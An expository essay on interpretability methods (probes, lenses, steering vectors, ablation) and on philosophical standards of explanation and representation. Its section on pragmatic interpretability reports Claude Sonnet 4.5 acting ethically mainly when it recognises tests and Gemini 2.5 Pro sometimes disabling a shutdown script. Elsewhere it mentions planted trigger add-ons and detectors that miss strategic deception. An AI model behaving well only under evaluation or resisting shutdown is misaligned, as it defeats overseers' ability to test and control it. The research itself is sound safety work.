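# Intervention success and readable content as standards of evidence in interpretability

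## Reading, steering and tracing a network's internal states

Researchers sometimes find that adding a particular direction to a language model's internal state switches on a behaviour, but none of their decoders can turn that direction into intelligible words.

Interpretability exists as a field because people design how a neural network trains but not what it learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a gap between what models do and what anyone can explain about how they do it. A direction that works as an intervention but can't be read is an example of this gap, because the researcher can control something without being able to say what it is. Whether that amounts to understanding depends a good deal on what "adding a direction" and "decoding" involve.

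### Reading an activation

A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each layer and token position it computes a list of numbers, an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model with 32 layers, the list has 4,096 entries. Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the activation of most interest is the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at a single position. Apart from some rescaling, each layer does this:

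new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

The vector at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until another layer deletes it. Later layers may not use it. They also note that the vector's individual entries have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that read and write it, without changing the model's behavior. Researchers therefore usually work with a direction, a fixed vector in activation space, and measure an activation h along a direction v by the dot product h·v.

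The most common reading tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. For example, a researcher might take a few thousand film reviews labelled favourable or unfavourable, run the model on each, and save the activation h at the last token. They then fit a weight vector w and an offset b so that σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, is near 1 for favourable reviews and near 0 for unfavourable ones. If the probe also works on new reviews, the label is recoverable from the activation. The model may still not use this information. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never uses.

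The logit lens needs no training. At its last layer, a model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix W, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The lens applies the same step, scores = Wh, to an activation h from the middle of the network. On the sequence A B C A B, it might show C entering the top twenty candidates halfway up and reaching first place at the end. However, W is suited to the format of the last layer, and middle layers often use a different one. Elhage and colleagues also found that in larger models the unembedding mostly interacts with a relatively small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to store other things. The lens therefore gives nearly equal scores to all tokens for a direction in that free part, even if the direction affects behaviour.

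Both tools start from a question the researcher has already chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations. It learns a large set of directions d₁, d₂, … such that a few of them together approximately reconstruct any activation:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, with almost every coefficient equal to zero

Each direction is an SAE feature. To label a feature, a researcher collects the passages where its coefficient is highest. If they are all about the Golden Gate Bridge, the researcher labels the feature "Golden Gate Bridge".

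### Changing an activation

Steering adds a direction to the activation while the model runs. The usual recipe takes the difference between two averages:

v = mean of h over one set of prompts − mean of h over a contrasting set

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, builds such vectors from 15 prompts that contain worked examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and 15 prompts without examples. Adding the result to a bare prompt can make the model perform the task. A steering vector of this origin is a function vector, and function vectors supply the clearest real instance of the puzzle, since some steer with over 90% accuracy while the logit lens turns them into incoherent lists of tokens.

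An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, replaces part or all of an activation with the value from a run on another input. For example, a researcher can save an activation from a run on "The capital of France is" and paste it into the same place during a run on "The capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the information that distinguishes the two prompts passes through that place. A researcher with a specific algorithm in mind can also predict what each swap should do, which is the idea behind causal abstraction.

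### Three standards

The literature contains three views, mostly unnamed, of what it takes to understand an internal state. Under the intervention standard, a state is understood when manipulating it changes the outcome predictably. Under the content standard, it is understood when one can say what it represents. Under the completeness standard, it is understood when one knows the parts, activities and organisation that produce the behaviour.

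Evidence for one kind of claim about a network's internal states does not automatically support another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates three inferences that researchers tend to conflate: from information being present to the model using it, from a component making a difference to the particular job it does, and from a list of jobs to the way they fit together. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer does not necessarily compute it. If changing those activations induces refusal, then intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. That result does not establish that the intervention has found *the* refusal mechanism,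 or that the effect will survive a new kind of attack.

### A toy network

All of this is easier to see in a network small enough to write down. Its state holds five numbers. Two of them, x and y, are inputs between 0 and 10. A gate g is either 0 or 1. The fourth, r, is a copy of x that an earlier layer left behind and that nothing later reads. The fifth, o, is an output slot, empty at first. One later layer writes

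o = ReLU(x + 10g − 10) + ReLU(y − 10g)

where ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The output layer reads o and nothing else.

When g is 0, the first term is ReLU(x − 10), which is 0 for every allowed x, and the second term is just y. When g is 1, the first term is x and the second is ReLU(y − 10), again 0. The network therefore returns y or x depending on the gate. Starting from x = 3, y = 5, g = 0 and r = 3, changes to the state have these effects:

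| Change to the state | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| g raised from 0 to 1 | 3 |
| g raised from 0 to 0.5 | 0 |
| g raised from 0 to 2 | 13 |
| r raised from 3 to 9 | 5 |
| x raised from 3 to 7 | 5 |
| g alone copied from a run with x = 7, y = 2, g = 1 | 3 |
| Whole state copied from that run | 7 |

The recipe for a steering vector finds the gate by averaging the state over many runs with g = 1 and subtracting the average over runs with g = 0. If x and y have the same averages in both groups, the difference is 1 in the g slot and 0 everywhere else. Adding it at strength α = 1 changes the output from 5 to 3. At half strength the output is 0, which is neither input, and at double strength it is 13, which is outside the range of both. Someone who had tried only α = 1 could switch the task reliably but would have no reason to expect 0 or 13. Anyone with the formula can calculate both, and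 this is roughly the difference between the intervention standard and the completeness standard.

The two interchange interventions in the table also differ in what we can learn from them. Copying g alone gives 3, exactly as the algorithm "return x if the gate is 1, otherwise y" predicts. Copying the whole state necessarily gives 7 because the later layer reads nothing else, so this result doesn't show which of the five numbers determined the output.

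The output layer gives the five slots (x, y, g, r, o) the weights (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). Applying it directly to the steering vector, as the logit lens would, gives 0 × 1 = 0, even though the gate decides the answer. By contrast, a probe can recover x from the copy r without error on every input, yet setting r to any value leaves the output unchanged. One failed intervention would not have distinguished r from x, because raising x also left the output at 5. That happened only because g was 0; when g is 1, the output is x.

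The gate g has readable content. A probe trained to predict which task the network is doing, "return x" or "return y", can read the answer perfectly from g, because any value above 0.5 means x. But a probe trained to predict the output number from g will learn nothing if x and y are drawn independently of the gate and from the same distribution. The outputs then have the same distribution whether g is 0 or 1, so even an arbitrarily powerful probe can't use g to predict them. The logit lens can only test for information about the output, so it can't detect the task information in g.

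In a trained transformer, unlike in this toy example, the five quantities would lie along arbitrary and probably overlapping directions, and nobody would know the formula.

### Decoders and questions in real models

Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet reveals it at once. The structure researchers find depends on how they can interact with the network, and interpretability now gives them a fair number of ways to do so.

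*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The logit lens skips the layers between an activation and the output, while the J-lens approximates their effect linearly. It takes the derivative of the final-layer state with respect to the activation, averages it over a thousand prompts and many positions, and uses this average as the linear approximation before applying the unembedding. The J-lens produces meaningful words in earlier layers where the logit lens gives uninterpretable ones, although its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network.

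A lens of this type also does better on the toy network, but it still misses the gate. Averaged over an even mix of gate settings, the derivative of the output is 0.5 for x and 0.5 for y, so both inputs become visible, and it is 0 for r, which is correct. For g, the derivative is −10 when the gate is 0 and +10 when the gate is 1 (leaving aside inputs of exactly 0 or 10), so the gate is invisible this time because its effects average to 0. A decoder built entirely from causal effects can therefore return nothing for a direction with a large causal effect, though this example doesn't show that the J-lens misses gates in real language models.

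De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, measured how much the choice of decoder matters by giving several decoders the same vectors from the open model Qwen3.6-27B. They built steering vectors for 334 concepts, each from 48 texts that express the concept and 48 that don't. A language-model judge then used each decoder's output to pick the right concept from ten candidates. With their own decoder, a model trained to write text that strongly activates a given direction, the judge was right in 95.8% of cases. It was right in 92.8% with a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words from which a second model tries to rebuild it, and in 85.3% with the J-lens. A long-established method, searching ten million tokens of ordinary web text for the passages that best match the direction,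 reached 61.4%. A researcher using only this last method would have judged well over a hundred vectors unreadable, although a better decoder could read most of them.

Those percentages slightly overstate how well the decoders work, because picking a concept from ten options is easier than naming it without any, and the vectors came from texts chosen to express a nameable concept. A vector that switches a task, like g, may not express one.

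In the same study, De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained small add-ons to the model, each of which reads one direction in the residual stream and writes another, so that a trigger in the prompt produces a planted list of words. Some triggers were ordinary words such as "Norway" or "violin", and others were three-digit codes. When given the directions the add-ons read, the new decoder named the trigger word in 69% of its samples and the numeric code in none. The corresponding figures for web-text search were 49% and 5%. Yet the add-ons with numeric triggers fired on 95.3% of fresh prompts containing their code and on 0.1% of prompts with other codes, so the new decoder's failure to name the codes did not show that the directions had no effect.

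Other decoders let the researcher choose the question. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model that receives activations in place of some of its input tokens, together with a question about them in plain English. The model rescales each vector to fit its own residual stream, adds it after the second layer, and then writes an answer. A researcher could use the same activation to ask which task is under way or which word comes next, much as with the two probes on g.

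A decoder that is itself a capable language model may guess the original prompt and answer from that guess. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found this failure to be severe and widespread among existing decoders of this type. A fluent answer may therefore reflect the decoder's own inference more than anything the original model had computed at that point.

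## Intervention as a test of explanation

The philosopher James Woodward has developed the intervention standard in the most detail. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that the possibility of intervention and manipulation is essential to causation and explanation. This view does not require a cause to have readable content.

### Causes and what-if questions

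If C causes E, then changing C in the right way changes E. The way matters, as a barometer shows. Its reading falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring a storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, also by Woodward, gives a harder case. An experimenter gives patients a drug that does nothing, and they recover because of the placebo effect. Recovery follows from the experimenter's manipulation of drug intake, even though the drug doesn't cause it.

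Woodward therefore defines the effect of X on Y through an idealised change to X alone, with the background circumstances B held constant:

effect = (Y when X is set to x, in B) − (Y when X is set to x′, in B)

The toy network returns y when its gate g is 0 and x when g is 1, so raising g from 0 to 1 changes the output by x − y. This change is −2 if x = 3 and y = 5, and +5 if x = 7 and y = 2. Because the gate's effect depends on x and y, a claim about that effect has to mention these background values.

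Woodward (1997) holds in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* that explaining an outcome means being able to answer what-if-things-had-been-different questions about it. According to Hitchcock and Woodward, the answers show what the outcome depends on. For example, an equation linking a plant's height to water and fertiliser explains the height because it also gives how tall the plant would have grown with less water.

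A steering result answers at least one such question, so it explains the behaviour of the steered model. But if adding a function vector makes a model give opposites on a bare prompt, that doesn't yet explain why the model gives opposites when the prompt contains worked examples. To find out, someone has to remove the vector's direction while the model processes those prompts and check whether it still gives opposites.

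### Four conditions on an intervention

Woodward's ideal intervention I, on a variable X with respect to an outcome Y, has to meet four conditions:

- **M1.** I is the only cause of X, so X no longer depends on its usual causes.
- **M2.** I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
- **M3.** Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- **M4.** I leaves the other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

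Whether steering meets them depends on what X is. X could be the activation's coordinate along the steering vector v, or the concept or task that the researcher takes v to stand for.

For the coordinate, M1 fails, though in a way that is easy to repair. Let u be v scaled to length 1. After steering, the coordinate is

u·h′ = u·h + α|v|

which still depends on the prompt through h. Replacing the coordinate with a fixed value c, by setting h′ = h − (u·h)u + cu, would meet the condition. A researcher who only wants to know what difference a known addition makes can usually live without this. M2 and M4 hold by arithmetic, because everything perpendicular to v stays as it was at that layer and position, and whatever changes later does so because of the addition. M3 holds if the researcher uses the same strength on every prompt. It fails if they look at each prompt and then choose α, much as an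 experimenter would spoil the barometer test by checking the air pressure before setting the needle.

For the concept, M2 is the hard condition to meet. Suppose that in the toy network the runs with g = 1 also had larger values of x, averaging 7 instead of 4. The usual recipe now gives a vector with 3 in the x slot, 1 in the gate slot and 3 in the slot for the unused copy of x. Adding it to the state x = 3, y = 5, g = 0 opens the gate but also raises x to 6, so the network returns 6. Changing the gate alone would have returned 3. A researcher who saw only that the output was no longer y might report that the vector had changed only the task.

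Real function vectors carry a similar risk. Nadaf's recipe subtracts the model's states on prompts without worked examples from its states on prompts with them, so the difference can include anything that comes with having examples, such as a longer prompt. Adding v also has a side effect unrelated to its contents. Transformer layers rescale the state to a standard length before processing it. If v is perpendicular to the state and equally long, the sum is about 1.41 times as long, so rescaling reduces everything else in the state to about 71% of its former strength. Any such vector would do the same, which is a good reason to compare a steering vector with random ones.

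For interventionists, Woodward's ideal defines what a causal claim means, and experiments try to approximate it. Hitchcock and Woodward say this of controlled experiments generally. On this view, the ideal is relevant to steering even if real steering always changes several things at once. Pounding an almond into paste, an example that goes back to John Locke, is far from the ideal because it changes so much besides the almond's colour that nobody would use it to study the effects of colour. Researchers can bring steering closer to the ideal by finding the unwanted differences between the two sets of prompts and balancing them, or by swapping a smaller part of the activation.

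### Stability, specificity and proportionality

Two causal claims can both pass this test and still differ greatly in what they explain. Woodward (2018) defends this point against critics in *Explanatory Autonomy*, and in his work on biology and causation he describes three ways causal relationships differ.

A relationship is stable if it still holds when background conditions change. In the toy network, the effect of x on the output is unstable because it vanishes whenever the gate is 0. Researchers have to test a steering vector's stability on new prompts and wordings, and the results so far are mixed. Joshi and colleagues point to work in which steering vectors became miscalibrated outside the conditions that researchers built them for.

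A cause can be specific in two senses. In the first, many different settings of the cause produce many different outcomes. A radio's tuning dial is specific in this sense, but its on-off switch isn't. In the toy network, x works like the tuning dial when the gate is 1, and the gate works like the switch. A function vector looks more like a switch, because there is no obvious reason why halving an "opposites" vector would produce half of an opposite. In the second sense, a cause is specific if it has few effects other than the intended one. Steering that turns on a task but also makes the text less fluent is less specific in this sense.

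Proportionality concerns how much detail a causal claim includes. If a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet card, "because the card was scarlet" is too narrow an explanation, since the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson card too. In a comment on Hitchcock's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Woodward ties proportionality to how fully a causal claim represents the range of dependency relations. Copying an entire activation of 4,096 numbers includes a lot of detail that may not matter. Copying a single direction includes much less, but could leave out something the behaviour depends on.

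These criteria may not pick out the right level of description. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that interventionist criteria either leave explanations at too low a level or push them so high that they become nearly vacuous. "The layer was in one of the states that make the model give an opposite" is a perfectly proportional but empty explanation of why it gave one. Woodward's 2018 paper reformulates proportionality and adds conditional irrelevance, which lets an explanation omit details that make no further difference once certain other variables are fixed. This helps but doesn't fully remove the worry. In the toy network, fixing the output slot o makes everything else irrelevant, but "the output is 5 because o is 5" explains very little.

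### Is control enough?

Ian Hacking based his argument that electrons are real on how experimenters use them. According to the London Review of Books' review of *Representing and Intervening*, a friend told him about a search for free quarks in which a physicist adjusted the charge on a tiny niobium ball by spraying it with positrons or electrons. Hacking concluded that if you can spray them, they are real. *Experimentation and scientific realism* (1983) argues that physicists may at first test the hypothesis that an entity exists, but once they systematically use it to manipulate other parts of nature, it has become a tool and is no longer hypothetical.

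Hacking's argument is about existence, so it has limited force here. A steering vector exists, since it is a list of numbers that the researcher computed. But it may not mark out something the network itself uses as a unit, and researchers have proved that steering vectors are not unique. Physicists also knew a good deal about the electrons in Hacking's example. J.J. Thomson measured their mass almost as soon as he identified them, and Hacking writes of devices that achieve well-understood effects.

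John Bickle's position is closer to steering. In *Structuralist Contributions*, Bickle describes research on the molecular and cellular basis of cognition as following an "intervene and track" model, in which scientists intervene on cells or molecules and then track changes in behaviour. *Laser Lights and Designer Drugs* (2020) applies this to optogenetics, which controls chosen neurons with light, and to designer drugs that act only on engineered receptors. Bickle argues that such experiments link mind to cellular and molecular activity "in a single bound", without working through the levels of mechanism in between. On this view, someone who adds a vector at layer 12 and records a language model's answers can explain something without describing layers 13 to 32.

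The analogy with neurobiology is weaker than it looks because a neurobiologist usually knows something about the target apart from its effect on behaviour, such as which receptor a drug binds to. A steering vector may have no description except the procedure that produced it.

*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* presents the opposing view within neuroscience, that neural interventions test causality while behavioural work provides understanding. It argues that detailed analysis of tasks and the behaviour they elicit is the better way to discover component processes and their algorithms. The toy network partly supports this. Flipping the gate once shows that the gate matters, but a person learns the network's rule by varying the inputs and watching the outputs.

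An interventionist can answer that those variations are interventions too. The more what-if questions someone can answer, the less a separate "why" question would add, and a person who could predict the toy network's output for every setting would in effect have its formula. But Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, observe that even a complete mathematical description of a language model as one giant function would be useless for explaining its behaviour in specific contexts. Anyone with that function could answer any what-if question by running it, so to understand the model, people also need generalisations short enough to reason with.

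### Missing effects and self-repair

A successful intervention may prove too little, but a failed one can also mislead. Researchers often test a component by ablation, which removes its contribution by setting it to zero or replacing it with an average or a value from another run. If the behaviour persists, they may wrongly conclude that the component didn't matter much.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might teach it to keep backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied individual attention heads across the whole range of pretraining text and found that such self-repair was widespread but incomplete and noisy.

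The word "repair" suggests a backup that switches on when something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation is already there. They asked four open models to judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons per model, the "core", that carried between 52.7% and 56.6% of the total effect on the verdict. They then varied the core's signal by a dose λ. At λ = +1 the core is untouched, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the value it would take on the opposite statement. For a direction r further along in the network, they measured how much it supported the correct verdict and fitted a line:

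E(λ) = own + γλ

If γ is negative, the direction is a counterweight. For example, if own = 1 and γ = −3, the direction contributes −2 in the untouched model, against the correct verdict, and +1 when the core's signal is removed. The coefficient γ is −3 in both cases, even though a helper seems to have switched on.

Of the 81 directions tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at ±½ with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. A backup that activated only above some threshold would not have produced a linear response. But the response levelled off past full inversion, so the lines predict the effects of very strong steering poorly.

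Ahmad and colleagues chose these directions because their output weights strongly promote or suppress words for truth or falsity, which makes the directions readable. But some had no effect in the untouched model and others worked against the verdict, so the words did not reliably indicate what the directions did.

A counterweight can make an ablation understate a component's importance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the core contributes 5 to the margin in favour of the right answer and the counterweight above contributes −2, and that the margin is their sum, 3. When the core is ablated, its contribution falls to 0 but the counterweight's rises to 1, so the margin falls by only 2, less than half of what the core contributed. If the counterweight is held at −2 during the ablation, the margin falls from 3 to −2, a drop of 5, which is the core's full contribution.

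Under the interventionist definition, as Millière and Buckner state it, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X changes Y when all other variables are held fixed. A simple ablation doesn't hold the other variables fixed, so backup components can compensate, and a null result doesn't refute a claim of direct causation. Holding the backups fixed would address this, but researchers must know which paths to hold. Ten possible backups give 1,024 combinations to hold or release, and some will put the network into states it never reaches by itself.

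### The causal ladder

Joshi and colleagues approach the same problems from statistics. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which sorts questions into three rungs:

| Rung | Question about refusal | What a positive answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations go with refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing them change refusal? | Changing them here affects refusal under the tested conditions |
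| Counterfactual | On this prompt, which got past the model's safeguards, what change would have made it refuse? | That change would have worked on this run |

Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder isn't enough to support a claim on a higher rung. Even a counterfactual result for one prompt doesn't extend to other prompts without an account of how the network's parts fit together.

They regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Anyone can rerun a deterministic network on the same prompt with one activation changed, but this only answers questions about activations. "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the harm?" is a question about a concept, and to answer it one has to know which change to the activation would count as recognising the harm.

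Choosing a rung still leaves the exact question open, and Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state an estimand, the precise quantity that would answer it. For a refusal vector it might be

average over prompts of [P(refusal with αv added) − P(refusal without it)]

If the vector raises refusals from 4% to 91% on a set of harmless requests, the estimated effect is 87 percentage points for those requests at that strength. Several hypotheses would predict the same number. The vector might encode the judgement that a request is harmful, a tendency to begin with an apology, or some of each. Hypotheses that the available experiments cannot distinguish form an equivalence class. A new experiment could split this class by adding the vector and asking the model whether a harmless request is dangerous. If the model refuses to help but still calls the request safe, that is evidence against the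 first hypothesis.

A steering result identifies a vector that can change the model's behaviour. The vector need not be necessary for that behaviour, because other components might also produce it. Claiming that the model represents refusal or honesty also requires the vector to correspond to an internal variable that the model uses in its computation. As evidence of this, Joshi and colleagues suggest looking for transfer to new kinds of input, effects confined to a limited part of the activation, and interventions that combine properly with the rest of the computation.

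A pilot review of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The count depends on how strictly one interprets verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors may use loosely out of habit.

### Judging methods by their use

For some purposes, a way to control a model's behaviour may be enough. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now favours proxy tasks, which are objective tasks that measure progress towards a larger goal, and recommends trying the simplest method first.

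Their leading example is a steering vector. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. This is close to what Hacking had in mind, because the researchers used the vector as an instrument to investigate something else. But the 8% is informative only if subtracting the vector didn't itself push the model towards misbehaviour. That is condition M2 again, so even a purely practical use relies on a causal assumption.

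Nanda and colleagues also give evidence against judging methods by internal measures. Their team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), largely tracking how well the features reconstructed activations, and came to think they had learned little from this. They had predicted that probes built from a few SAE features would generalise better to new kinds of data, but this proved mostly false. SAEs also did no better than ordinary steering at suppressing evaluation awareness, though they remained useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

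Pragmatic work can use readable content to form a hypothesis and then test it with an intervention. When the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, they first read its written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing its maths problems or allowing shutdown came first. To test this, they changed the prompt to give shutdown absolute priority, and the model always complied.

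Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if the task identifies structure that also matters outside it. If two internal explanations would both produce success on the proxy but one would fail on the real target, a researcher can't tell from the score which one they have. They cite edits to models' knowledge that revert when someone paraphrases the question.

Nanda and colleagues would accept much of this. They warn about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable when people optimise for it, and describe a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". Such a detector would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. They recommend continually trying to refute one's own results and testing on different data. Joshi and colleagues add a way to decide which data to test on. If sentiment and topic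 always varied together in the examples used to derive a vector, for instance, the important test is on examples where one varies without the other.

Some interventions require a more precise account of a model's representations than others. Joshi and colleagues propose that steering may need only the right subspace, a set of directions within which related concepts can remain mixed, whereas editing a particular piece of knowledge requires separating the individual concepts.

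## What it takes for an internal state to have content

Someone who calls a vector "the refusal direction" may mean only that adding it makes the model refuse. Often they also mean that the vector represents refusal, much as a cross on a map represents a church. The content standard applies to this stronger claim, and using the standard requires an account of what would make the claim true.

### Vehicles and contents

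Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the thing that represents, such as the ink on a map, the firing rate of a neuron or a direction in activation space. The content is what the vehicle stands for.

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" both for parts of a network and for what those parts represent. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an introductory essay on the distinction, finds both uses in one well-known paper on image classifiers. One sentence of that paper describes features as "connected by weights", which puts them inside the network. Another describes neurons for recognising "dog related features", which puts them in the picture. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend the distinction because it splits one muddled question into two clear ones: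 what a model represents, and which parts of the network carry that content.

When a steering vector is unreadable, researchers know the vehicle exactly but don't know its content. For the toy network's gate, the vehicle is the third slot, and its content when g is 1 is something like "return x". Nobody could work out that content from the number 1 alone.

### From decoding to representing

Neuroscientists faced this problem earlier. They train classifiers on patterns of brain activity, just as interpretability researchers train probes on activations. If a classifier can tell which of two images a person was looking at, they often conclude that the brain region represents the difference. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false. According to the dictum, being able to decode information from neural activity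 is strong evidence about what the activity represents.

There is a respectable case for the dictum that information decoded from a brain region is represented there. If a region represents something, the rest of the brain must have a way to read it out. Many neuroscientists think that downstream neurons do this by taking a weighted sum of their inputs, as a linear classifier does. Whatever information the classifier can use, the brain can therefore presumably use too. Philosophers who think that representing something means carrying information about it have a further reason to trust decoding. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that, on this view, there is no special barrier to language models representing the world.

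Linear classifiers exploit any difference between conditions, including differences the brain doesn't use. One brain-imaging study decoded the direction of visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but with only 65% accuracy from V5/MT+, the area that specialises in motion. Yet most cells in V5/MT+ encode direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion at all. Ranking the regions by decoding accuracy would therefore misidentify V1 as the more specialised for motion. The difference in accuracy seems to come from a bias in how V1 responds, which is absent from V5/MT+.

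Failure to decode information from a brain area does not show that the area lacks it. Recordings from single neurons in macaques show that certain face-processing areas strongly represent whose face the animal is seeing, but classifiers couldn't recover identity from brain scans of the same areas. Successful decoding, in turn, does not establish the format in which information is represented. The simulation in *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* recovered the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features, although these are different representational schemes.

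Researchers studying a network can record every activation exactly, whereas a neuroscientist's scanner blurs many neurons together. But a probe can still pick up information that the network doesn't use. When the toy network's gate is 1, a probe on the unused copy r predicts the output perfectly, so linking decoded information to behaviour isn't enough to establish content either. Ritchie and colleagues make the same point about V1, whose activity predicts whether a person is perceiving a visual illusion even though V1 mainly encodes simple properties such as orientation.

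Part of this dispute is about the word "representation". Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compare how philosophers, neuroscientists, cognitive scientists and computer scientists use it, and distinguish four things an internal state may have: information, usefulness for the system's goals, a usable format, and actual use. They illustrate several of these with a rat looking for food in a maze. Details of wall texture might be encoded in its brain in an easily readable format but be useless for finding cheese. Signals leaving the retina contain an object's identity, which is very useful, but in a format that needs much more processing before anything can act on it.

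From these, Baker and colleagues define three levels of representation that researchers work with. At Level 1, any state that carries information is a representation, which is how much of machine learning uses the term. Level 2 requires the state to be useful or usable by the system, and Level 3 requires the system to use it. Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, because each suits different research. By these definitions, r is a representation at Level 1, and also at Level 2 if linear decodability is the criterion, but not at Level 3.

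When a direction steers a model well but the logit lens produces nothing readable from it, the direction evidently still has a format that the later layers can use.

### Three tests for a language model

Level 1 is purely informational, so it can't explain misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing glasses that swap left and right, who reaches left for an object on the right. Their visual state misrepresents where the object is, yet it carries as much information about the scene as it did without the glasses. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* therefore proposes three criteria for a pattern of activations h to represent a property Z, and describes an experiment for each.

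**Information.** The activations must carry information about Z, and a probe that works on unseen examples shows that they do. The quantity of interest is the mutual information

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

which is the uncertainty about Z before seeing the activation minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If Z is whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and both are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe's expected loss can't fall below the remaining uncertainty, so a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number.

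**Use.** The system must use the information about Z for its task. To test this, a researcher changes the activation so that probes become less certain about Z but read other properties roughly as before, then checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If removing information about grammatical number brings these to about 50% each, the model was using it. A shift to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would not be evidence of this, because the model would still be distinguishing singular from plural.

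The state must be able to **misrepresent** Z. In a hypothetical example, BERT, an older language model, rates "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that an activation encodes "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes this activation until probes classify the word as a noun, leaving its other properties alone. If BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the original activation had misrepresented the word.

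The toy network can fail in this way too. Suppose an earlier layer sets the gate g according to an instruction. The instruction is to return y, with x = 3 and y = 5, but the layer wrongly sets g to 1 and the network returns 3. Setting g to 0 changes the output to 5, so the fault lay in what g represented and not in the later layer.

The use test is difficult to run. Nobody knows how the later layers use the activation, so Harding requires the change to work for every plausible probe, which in practice means training several. Researchers also can't control for every other property, so they have to choose which ones matter. The result also depends on the type of change. A probe on the toy network's gate is least certain at g = 0.5, but setting g to 0.5 makes the network return 0 when x = 3 and y = 5. A researcher who expected a mixture of 3 and 5 might conclude that the edit had broken something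 else. Replacing g at random with 0 or 1 would have returned 3 half the time and 5 the other half.

A model can also make only partial use of the information it carries. Kwon (2026) reports in *They Infer What You Meant* that models represent a person's purpose in writing a message more reliably than they act on that purpose.

Not everyone requires all three criteria. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) keeps criteria similar to information and use but calls misrepresentation redundant for its purposes. Harding regards all three as building blocks for a theory of representation, without claiming that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

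A more basic obstacle for an unreadable direction is that each experiment starts with a property Z and a set of labelled examples, so it can only test content that someone has already proposed.

### Content from successful use

Suppose dogs normally produce a certain state in an animal, and in poor light a horse produces it too. The state might mean "dog" and be wrong about the horse, or it might mean "a dog, or a horse in poor light" and be right. Correlation is consistent with both interpretations. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026) use it in *The Concept of Representation in ML* to argue that similar activations in different models don't show what those models represent.

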